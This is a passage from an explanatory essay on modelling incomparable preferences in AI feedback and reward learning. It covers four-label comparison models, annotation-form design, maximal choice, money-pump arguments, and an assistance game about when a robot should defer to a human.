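Two utilities cannot represent these judgments. For each topic, some utility must score the short answer on that topic above the longer answer that omits it. No single utility can do this for both diet and exercise. It would have to score the diet answer above the exercise-and-medicine answer, which must score at least as high as the exercise answer. It would also have to score the exercise answer above the diet-and-medicine answer, which must score at least as high as the diet answer. The diet answer would then score higher than itself. Each topic therefore needs its own utility, so three topics need three and ten topics need ten.

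With many qualities, however, nearly every pair becomes incomparable. If each of two answers is equally likely to be better on each of ten independent qualities, one answer is better on all ten in only 1 of every 512 pairs, on average. Most people would still prefer one answer in many of the other pairs.

One solution is to have each utility weight the qualities in a way the annotator finds reasonable. Suppose the annotator thinks comfort should count for between 30% and 70%. The same pairs among F, F+ and G remain incomparable. But if further editing raised the frank answer to 8 for information and 6 for comfort, it would score 7.4 with comfort at 30% and 6.6 with comfort at 70%, while G would score 4.2 and 5.8. The frank answer would then be better than G despite offering slightly less comfort.

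Decision analysts sometimes use a veto instead. Cailloux and Destercke describe a simplified rule under which one option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of three qualities and is not worse by 2 or more points on the third. An answer with scores of 1, 1 and 0 does better on two qualities than one with scores of 0, 0 and 2, but it is 2 points worse on the third, so the pair is incomparable.

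The same rule can turn a cycle into incomparability. Answers with scores of (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2) form a cycle if the answer that is better on more qualities always wins. Each winner is better on two qualities but trails by 2 points on the third, so the veto leaves all three pairs unranked. If every score were 10% lower, the deficits would be too small for a veto and the cycle would return.

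### A model with four labels

The theory so far assumes that people give exact and consistent verdicts. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) models verdicts as random. In the paper, people compare trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what a program did, but the same model can describe comparisons of answers. Each comparison gets one of four labels: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable.

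Write δ₁ for how much better the first answer is than the second on one quality, δ₂ for the difference on another, and so on. Drago and colleagues require that:

- if all the differences are close to zero, "equal" is the most likely label;
- if the first answer is better by the same large amount on every quality, "first is better" is the most likely, and likewise for the second;
- if the first answer is better on some qualities and worse on others, all by the same large amount, "incomparable" is the most likely.

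Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model meets these conditions by giving each label a weight:

$$w(\text{first is better}) = e^{(\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_d)/2}, \qquad w(\text{second is better}) = e^{-(\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_d)/2}$$

$$w(\text{equal}) = e^{\alpha}, \qquad w(\text{incomparable}) = e^{\gamma s + \beta}$$

The probability of a label is its weight divided by the sum of all four. Here d is the number of qualities, and s measures how far the differences are from their average $\bar\delta$:

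$$s = \sqrt{(\delta_1 - \bar\delta)^2 + \dots + (\delta_d - \bar\delta)^2}$$

With two qualities, s is |δ₁ − δ₂|/√2. The parameters α and β set how readily people answer "equal" and "incomparable", and γ sets how strongly they react to conflict between the qualities. With one quality and no "incomparable" label, the formula becomes Davidson's model of ties.

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0 and γ is 1. If the first answer is better by 3 on information and worse by 3 on comfort, the sum of the differences is 0 and s is 6/√2, or about 4.24. The weights are then 1 for each answer, 1.65 for "equal" and 69.6 for "incomparable", so the chance of "incomparable" is 69.6/73.2, or about 95%. Other differences give these percentages:

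| Differences | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 21.5 | 21.5 | 35.5 | 21.5 |
| (3, 3) | 88.2 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| (3, −3) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 95.0 |
| (7, 1) | 43.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 55.3 |

The model also reproduces the judgments about F, F+ and G. With the scores given earlier, it predicts "incomparable" about 99% of the time for both F against G and F+ against G. For F+ against F, its most likely label is "F+ is better", at 47%.

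In the last row of the table, "incomparable" is wrongly the most likely label, although the first answer is better on both qualities. This happens because s measures whether the differences vary in size, even when they all favor the same answer. Drago and colleagues show that with two qualities, keeping γ below about 0.71 prevents this error. With γ at 0.5, for example, the chance of "first is better" in that row rises to 85%. With three qualities, γ must lie between about 0.31 and 0.61. With four or more, no value of γ both meets the original conditions and prevents the error.

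### The cost of a fourth label

The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the score differences, so it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more qualities, any model that meets their three conditions has a non-convex loss for at least one label.

The loss for the label "incomparable" is not convex. The label fits well when one answer is more informative and the other is more comforting. In the example, differences of (3, −3) and (−3, 3) in informativeness and comfort both give a loss of 0.05, but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives a loss of 1.54. A convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

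Training can therefore settle on a solution that is not the best one. Drago and colleagues analyse a version of the model in which each quality is a weighted sum of known features. Their bound on the error at the best solution shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. At other solutions where training could stop, the bound includes a term that does not shrink and that grows with the share of "incomparable" labels. With two qualities, a slower procedure can find the best solution if there is one, but the researchers know of no efficient procedure for three. The lack of a guarantee that training will find the best solution may matter less for language models, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters and its training has no such guarantee even with ordinary labels.

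A second problem is that even unlimited labels may not reveal the qualities behind them. With two qualities, we cannot tell from the data which is which or how much they conflict. If we double how far each difference is from their average and halve γ, every prediction stays the same. For example, differences of (7, 1) with γ at 1 predict the same labels as differences of (10, −2) with γ at 0.5, even though one answer is better on both qualities in the first case and the qualities conflict in the second.

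With three or more qualities, the ambiguity is much worse, because the probabilities depend only on the sum of the differences and on s. Differences of (2, −1, −1) and (1, 1, −2) have the same sum and s, so they give the same label probabilities. Yet the first describes an answer that is much better on one quality and slightly worse on two, while the second describes one that is slightly better on two and much worse on one. Infinitely many such changes can be made to the qualities of all answers at once without altering any prediction.

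Comparisons that are varied enough always determine the sum of the qualities. A developer who trains a language model on the sum can therefore use the learned rewards safely, and can still predict which pairs people will call incomparable. With two qualities, a policy that is best for some weighting of the learned rewards is also best for some weighting of the true rewards. With three, this holds only for nearly equal weightings, and other weightings have a weaker guarantee.

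Drago and colleagues conjecture that four labels can reveal only a limited number of qualities, whatever the model. The uniqueness result of Dubra and colleagues suggests that much of the limit comes from this formula. If people labelled every pair exactly and used "incomparable" only when the qualities conflicted, the boundary between "better" and "incomparable" would reveal each quality that affects the verdicts, up to its scale and zero point. A formula that used the direction of the differences as well as their sum and spread might preserve more of this information.

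### A demonstration on a grid

Drago and colleagues tested the model on a program that moves around a grid of 25 cells for 20 steps. Its two goals are to reach a target in the bottom right corner and to reach the top row. These goals conflict because time spent at the target cannot be spent in the top row. A separate version has a third goal, to stay away from two obstacles. For each of ten runs, the researchers generated 5,000 comparisons and used them to estimate how rewarding each cell was for each goal.

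With two goals, the estimates matched the target almost exactly and had the right pattern from the top row to the bottom. With three goals, part of the penalty for being near an obstacle appeared in the estimates for the other two goals, as the theory predicts.

A simulated expert, not a person, labelled these comparisons. It chose labels at random according to the model's own formula, and the learner received the expert's true value of γ. The demonstration supports the mathematics of recovering rewards but provides no evidence that people use "incomparable" as the formula predicts. Nobody has yet tested the model on answers from a language model.

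### Asking about each quality

A developer could avoid much of the ambiguity by asking annotators separately which answer is more informative and which is more comforting. Drago and colleagues cite several projects that collect separate feedback on qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each quality then has its own labels and reward, so nobody has to infer the qualities from overall verdicts.

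These labels show where qualities conflict, but not whether the annotator can resolve the conflict. Someone who finds F more informative and G more comforting may still clearly prefer G, because a grieving owner mostly needs comfort. Separate questions therefore identify outputs that a person finds incomparable only if annotators are also asked for an overall verdict and can answer "incomparable". They also take more time and miss any quality the developer did not think to ask about.

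Another method gives the annotator a weighting, such as 70% information and 30% comfort, and asks which answer is better under it. This could also reveal the individual qualities, but Drago and colleagues object that annotators would have to put a number on each quality and combine the numbers. Because the weighting specifies how to trade off the qualities, the labels would also hide any incomparability in the annotator's own judgment.

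Some researchers try to find several qualities in ordinary two-way labels. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, use a language model or reward model to turn each answer into a long vector. They subtract the rejected answer's vector from the chosen one's in about 550,000 comparisons, then find the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction serves as a separate reward.

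Some directions matched recognisable qualities. With Gemma 2B, an ordinary reward model got 50.6% of comparisons right on user-friendliness and 69.0% on humour, while the best of 100 directions got 79.8% and 96.4%. Choosing the best direction on the test questions exaggerates its accuracy, since there were fewer than 100 questions for each quality. The best of 100 sets of random guesses on 84 questions would score about 64%. Both scores are well above that, so the directions probably carry information about these qualities.

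This method still ranks every pair of answers. For a new user, Luo and colleagues use a small sample of the user's choices to combine the directions into one weighted score. If the directions disagree about F and G, the qualities may conflict, but the two-way labels don't show whether anyone found that conflict impossible to resolve.

### Sets of plausible rewards and rankers that abstain

A developer can also learn a set of rewards that are all plausible given the data, and rank two answers only if every reward in the set agrees. The rule looks the same as representation by several utilities, but Cailloux and Destercke explain that here a pair may be unranked only because the developer does not yet know the person's complete ranking. In principle, more comparisons would narrow the set to a single reward and rank every pair, whereas no amount of data should rank F and G if the person really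 finds them incomparable.

With forced choices, more data can make the result worse. As in the earlier fit, a Bradley–Terry model ranks F+ above G and G above F, even though annotators split evenly on both pairs with G. If a developer trains ten such models on small samples, the models may rank G differently, which leaves the pairs with G unranked. With large samples, all ten produce the same order, so the developer becomes confident in two rankings that the annotators' choices don't support. The set of rewards captures only the developer's uncertainty unless it includes models that allow for incomparability and the data contain labels for it.

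The two interpretations also lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose a developer learns only that, of three answers, an annotator finds none better than A. If the annotator has a complete ranking without ties, A must rank above the other two, but if the annotator's preferences may be incomplete, A could be incomparable with both.

A simpler method is abstention, where a ranker might order two answers only when it gives one of them at least a 70% chance of winning. In the same fit, only F+ against F meets that threshold, so the ranker would put F+ above F and correctly leave G unranked against both.

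This success depends on annotators having compared F+ with G. Without those comparisons, the fit would strongly favour F+, and the ranker would put it above G. The ranker would also abstain on two condolence messages that differ only in sentence order, although annotators would call them equal. No threshold on a single score can handle an annotator who notices a small improvement to either answer but still cannot rank the improved answer against the other.

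Drago and colleagues therefore warn against confusing incomparability with abstention. A model abstains when it is too uncertain to make a prediction, whereas a model trained on "incomparable" labels can confidently predict that people will decline to rank F and G. A developer may want both the label and the option to abstain, since a model can also be uncertain whether people will find two answers incomparable.

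### Labels for an annotation form

The four labels leave out ignorance. Drago and colleagues treat incomparability as a conflict between qualities, but an annotator who doesn't know the right dose of a sedative may also choose "incomparable" if the form has no better option. The model would then learn a conflict between qualities that doesn't exist. A form could offer these choices:

| Label | What it records | Use in training |
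|---|---|---|
| The first is better, or the second is better | A preference | An ordinary comparison |
| They are equally good | Indifference | Evidence that the answers match on every quality |
| Each is better in some way, and I can't say which matters more | Incomparability | Evidence of a conflict between qualities |
| I don't know enough to judge | Ignorance | No evidence about the answers; ask an expert |

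A separate question could cover whether both answers are bad, since that can be true under any of these labels. The wording in the table is also easier to understand than "incomparable", which some annotators may take to mean that the answers are about different things.

Even with these labels, annotators might mark close calls as incomparable. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, and a 1997 study by Ravi Dhar in which people did so more often when the options were similarly attractive. People can therefore decline to choose for either reason. But Nielsen and Rigotti's participants nearly always answered "exactly the same" when they compared a gamble with itself, which suggests that people can distinguish the labels in simple cases.

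The greater risk is that annotators will use "incomparable" to avoid effort. An annotator paid by the comparison can choose it without reading either answer, and nobody can prove that the judgment is wrong. Such labels would bias the model as well as add noise. Suppose the true differences between two answers on the two qualities are (6, 6), and annotators choose "incomparable" 10% of the time out of laziness. With the earlier parameters, the model predicts this label only 0.2% of the time. Matching the 10% while keeping the sum the same would change the estimated differences to about (8.7, 3.3), creating a false gap between the qualities.

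No single value of β can correct this error for all pairs. A value high enough to explain why lazy annotators label clear pairs "incomparable" would make that label far too likely on close pairs. A developer could instead add to the model a chance that an annotator answers without looking, keep it constant across pairs, and estimate it separately for each annotator.

Several checks could help with that estimate. The form could sometimes show two identical answers, which annotators should label "equally good", or an answer beside a copy with one sentence clumsily rewritten, where they should prefer the original. An annotator who often calls these pairs incomparable is probably not reading them. On a sample of other pairs, annotators could also judge information and comfort separately. If they use the "incomparable" label carefully, they should use it mostly on pairs where those two judgments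 conflict.

The developer could also make the "incomparable" label take some effort to use. Cailloux and Destercke mention an experiment by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer in which options counted as incomparable if a person would pay a small price to postpone the choice. An annotation form could ask for a short explanation instead of a payment. But if only "incomparable" required one, annotators who were torn might pick an answer at random to save time. Asking for a reason with every label would make the effort more equal, although it would slow down the easy comparisons.

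No public dataset from 2025 or 2026 appears to separate "equally good" from "cannot compare" for language-model answers. The closest precedent is Christiano and colleagues' work on video clips, which used "equally good" responses in training but not "cannot compare" responses. Drago and colleagues reviewed work on human feedback with several objectives and found none that treats incomparability as a separate outcome.

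## Choosing an answer when none is best

When a grieving owner asks whether their dog would have lived with earlier treatment, a system has to reply even if annotators can label the frank and gentle answers as incomparable. It can do this without having a best answer.

### Optimal and maximal answers

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, separates two standards that people often confuse, optimality and maximality. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better.

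Suppose the frank answer F and the gentle answer G are both better than the stock phrases S but incomparable with each other. Neither F nor G is at least as good as the other, so no answer is optimal. But no answer is better than F or G, so both are maximal.

| Judgments | Optimal answers | Maximal answers |
|---|---|---|
| F and G equally good, both above S | F and G | F and G |
| F and G incomparable, both above S | None | F and G |
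| F above G, G above S, S above F | None | None |

If preferences over a finite set of answers form a partial order, at least one answer is maximal, meaning that no other answer is better. We can find one by starting from any answer and repeatedly moving to a better one. Transitivity ensures that we never return to an answer we have left, so the search must end. In a cycle, the search never ends, which is why Nash-based methods randomize instead.

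Sen argues that choosing a maximal option can be fully reasoned. In one example, a person can stop only one of two attacks. The first would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the second would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After careful thought, the person may be unable to rank these two outcomes but still conclude that either is less terrible than the destruction of all Iraq.

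Sen calls a gap in a ranking tentative if more information or thought might close it, and assertive if it remains once the reasoning is finished. Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it couldn't tell which of two haystacks was better, probably had a tentative gap, but either haystack was better than starving. Sen points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that people may also have to choose before they have finished judging.

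### Five ways to respond

A system with several maximal answers could pick one by any convenient rule, such as taking the shortest. This takes almost no effort and suits a request for a quiz-team name, because a user who dislikes the name can ask for another. But a fixed rule used millions of times has the same effect as a preference. If the rule is to pick the frankest answer, every grieving owner gets that answer, although nobody judged it better.

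Randomizing among the maximal answers avoids this uniformity. It suits someone who asks for a dinner idea every evening and likes variety. But it also treats people with the same question differently, which would be hard to defend in letters about tenants' rights. Language models already sample their answers at random, but they may also produce answers like S, which are not maximal.

A system could also show several answers. Someone writing to a friend whose dog has died could read a warm message and a list of practical offers, then use parts of both. But several answers take longer to read, and sometimes one defeats the purpose of another. If the dog's owner sees a frank answer beside a gentle one, they still learn that an earlier visit to the vet would probably have saved the dog.

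For a trip, the system might ask whether price or speed matters more. Asking takes a little of the user's time and helps only if the user has a view. It can also reveal too much, since an owner asked to choose between honesty and comfort can guess the honest answer.

Finally, the system can leave the decision to the user. This suits someone choosing between a job abroad and staying near a sick parent. The system can explain the likely consequences of each and correct factual mistakes without recommending either. One reason to do this, from Sen's 1997 paper, is that people may care who makes a choice as well as what the choice is. However, some users want a recommendation, and a system that withholds recommendations too readily will withhold them even when one option is plainly worse.

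The grieving owner has no decision to make, and showing the answers or asking about them may reveal the frank answer. The system may therefore have to pick one itself, using any clue in the message about what the owner wants to hear.

### Money pumps for cycles

Picking any maximal answer is reasonable once, but a series of such choices can leave a person worse off. Philosophers study this problem with money-pump arguments, which are meant to show that certain preferences are irrational because they can lead a person to pay for something they could have kept for free.

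*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) begins with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The professor holds A. A dean offers to replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A, charging $20 each time. The professor accepts each trade and ends up with contract A again, $60 poorer.

A professor who knew about all three offers in advance could avoid this. They would foresee that accepting B leads to paying for A again, so they would stop at C. Gustafsson therefore describes another pump that works even with foresight. Let A− be contract A minus a payment so small that the professor still prefers A− to B. The dean makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the process:

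1. Pay the small amount and keep A, which means ending up with A−.
2. If the professor refuses, swap A for B.
3. If the professor refuses again, swap A for C.

The professor reasons backwards. At the third offer they would take C, because they prefer it to A. The second offer is in effect a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A− and B, so they pay. They could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but with their preferences they would not have refused them all.

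A language model could waste computing power in a similar way. Suppose it keeps replacing its draft answer with another that most people prefer to it. In a Condorcet cycle, it would go from A to C to B and back to A. A limit on the number of revisions would stop the loop, but the final answer would then depend on the limit.

### Money pumps for incomplete preferences

Incomplete preferences create a different risk. F+, the improved frank answer, is better than F, but both are incomparable with G. A system starts with F+ and accepts any revision that doesn't make its answer worse:

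1. It replaces F+ with G, which is not worse than F+.
2. It replaces G with F, which is not worse than G.

The system now has F, although it could have kept the better answer F+. Neither step went against a preference.

Unlike the professor with cyclic preferences, this system doesn't have to go along with the scheme. It could keep F+ or stop at G. Gustafsson accepts that the pump is therefore not a reliable way to exploit anyone, but argues that it still reveals a fault in the preferences. If a sequence of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be irrational too, yet incomplete preferences seem to permit both steps.

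Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that an agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After replacing F+ with G, the system would refuse F.

Thornley also argues that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences. Suppose it did. The agent has turned down X, so the policy rules out Y, which is worse than X, and leaves only Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so everything the agent could still get is worse than X. An agent that foresaw this would not have turned down X. The proof assumes that the agent knows which offers are coming, can reason backwards and has transitive strict preferences, so it does not apply to an agent whose preferences form a cycle.

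The main objection to the policy is that it makes choices depend on the past. Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Under Thornley's policy, two systems with the same preferences may both hold G and be offered F, but only the one that gave up F+ has to refuse. If F is an acceptable replacement for G, it is hard to see why F+ should matter once it is no longer available.

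This dependence seems harmless for a system that revises drafts, because it can save the earlier drafts and compare each new one with all of them. The policy is less useful when the system cannot remember what it turned down, for example because it made that choice in another conversation. The money pump is therefore a good reason to keep records, but a weak reason to act as if F+ and G had a definite order.

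### A game about when to defer

A system also has to decide when to ask. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study this with an assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing them exactly. The game builds on earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and has three stages:

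1. The human makes some choices, and the robot uses them to estimate the human's utility.
2. The robot considers a new action. It can carry out the action, do nothing, or defer to the human.
3. If the robot defers, the human either approves the action or switches the robot off, which keeps things as they were.

Suppose the human has a single utility function, and the robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Acting is worth 1 on average. Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes is worth 2, because the human approves the action only when it is good. If the human makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, deferring is worth 1.1, slightly more than acting. At 40%, deferring is worth 0.8, and the robot does better by acting alone.

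If the robot is certain that the action is worth 4, it gains nothing by deferring, and any human error makes deferring worse. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that robots must represent their uncertainty. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that used only a single best estimate of the utility never deferred.

Forced choices can make a consistent person look error-prone. Suppose an owner cares about information and comfort, and the answers have the scores used earlier: 7 and 2 for F, 8 and 3 for F+, and 3 and 7 for G. When forced to choose, the owner weighs the two qualities slightly differently each time. Information gets 50% of the weight on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The owner always picks F+ over F, but picks F over G only when information gets more than 5/9 of the weight, which happens about 29% of the time.

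A robot that assumes a single utility will treat the 29% as mistakes. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will give the owner G without asking. Benavoli and colleagues instead let people report that two options are incomparable, and have the robot learn several utilities. In this version, a human who makes no mistakes approves an action if it is better on every utility and blocks it otherwise, which gives the robot a reason to defer. They conclude that acting alone never dominates deferring to such a human, meaning it is never better on every utility.

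This allows the robot to defer but does not always require it to. If the action offers more information and doing nothing offers more comfort, neither acting nor deferring dominates. The robot then needs a further rule, such as "when in doubt, ask".

The conclusion also depends on how the robot handles uncertainty. Suppose an action will either add 10 to information and take 1 from comfort, or do the reverse, with equal probability. In either case, the human would find the action incomparable with doing nothing and would block it. But if the robot averages the two cases first, acting gains 4.5 on each utility and deferring gains nothing, so acting dominates. The argument for deferring is secure only if the robot considers each possible pair of utilities separately.

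The guarantee also assumes that the robot's only aim is to satisfy the human's preferences. Human mistakes can again make deferring the worse choice. The loss from asking must be small too. In the example with one utility, asking a human who makes no mistakes is worthwhile only if that loss is less than 1. Garber and colleagues object that the guarantee can fail if the robot and the human have different beliefs about the world. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this objection and leave the problem to future work.

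Benavoli and colleagues also call current alignment procedures "flawed from the start" because they force annotators to choose. Their result supports the narrower criticism that forced choices hide one reason for a robot to ask, though a robot that is uncertain enough about a single utility may still do so.

### Values behind preferences

Both versions of the game treat satisfying human preferences as the goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor measure of what people value. A preference records that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. People construct their preferences from values such as honesty and kindness, and sometimes those values don't determine which option is better. One of the paper's examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country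 that offers material security but no political freedom.

One proposal models human decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options on each value separately, combines these evaluations where possible, and then decides. The second stage may leave some pairs of options unranked. A single score leaves out this possibility and hides the reasons for any trade-off.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a score can work well in a system limited to tasks such as buying groceries, planning trips or doing mathematics homework, because people often know how to weigh one value against another in these tasks. They object more strongly to scores in a general assistant that helps someone over a long period. Such an assistant might steer people towards particular careers before they have formed a preference. In their view, a good assistant helps the user make an informed choice and stays neutral about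 which option is best.

They also point out that annotators usually judge how well an answer meets a standard, such as helpfulness, rather than what they want for themselves. On this view, developers should agree on what a good assistant does and use annotators' choices as evidence about that standard. This would help in the grieving owner's case only if the standard covered conflicts between honesty and comfort. If it only required both, annotators would face the same difficulty.

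Benavoli and colleagues briefly respond that they do not fully endorse the utilitarian view that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise, but they leave the philosophical question aside. Their model shows that a developer can drop the assumption of completeness and still treat preferences as the target. This answers the objection that preferences may have gaps, but not the objection that preferences leave out people's reasons.

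Sen's lecture also suggests that options can be comparable even when the values involved lack a common unit. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose between them without measuring both on one scale. A general assistant should therefore stay neutral when the user's values, applied to the facts, leave the options unranked, not just because a question involves several values.

### The case for completing the order

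One argument for a complete ranking is that the system has to output something. Thornley rejects this argument because an agent can choose arbitrarily between two options without being indifferent between them. The system can give the owner G without ranking G at least as high as F+.

A stronger argument for an explicit trade-off is that people can inspect and contest it. Suppose a developer publishes a rule that comfort counts for 60% and information for 40% when someone is grieving. G then scores 5.4 and F+ scores 5.0, so the system gives the gentle answer. Anyone can work out that the result would change if comfort counted for less than about 56%. A vet might object that owners with another dog at home need the list of early signs, and the developer could add an exception. Objecting would be much harder if the preference for gentle answers had emerged from thousands of forced labels without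 anyone choosing it.

A published rule also treats similar cases alike, and it prevents the slide from F+ to G to F without requiring a record of earlier drafts. But the 60% figure is more precise than anyone's judgment, and it applies even to owners who would weigh the two qualities differently. People may also come to treat the rule's output as a finding about which answer is better.

The three stages that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe suggest a way to reduce that risk. The system could leave F+ and G unranked when it evaluates them and apply the 60% rule only when it has to choose one. The developer could then change the rule without collecting new labels, and the system could ignore it whenever a user says which quality matters more.
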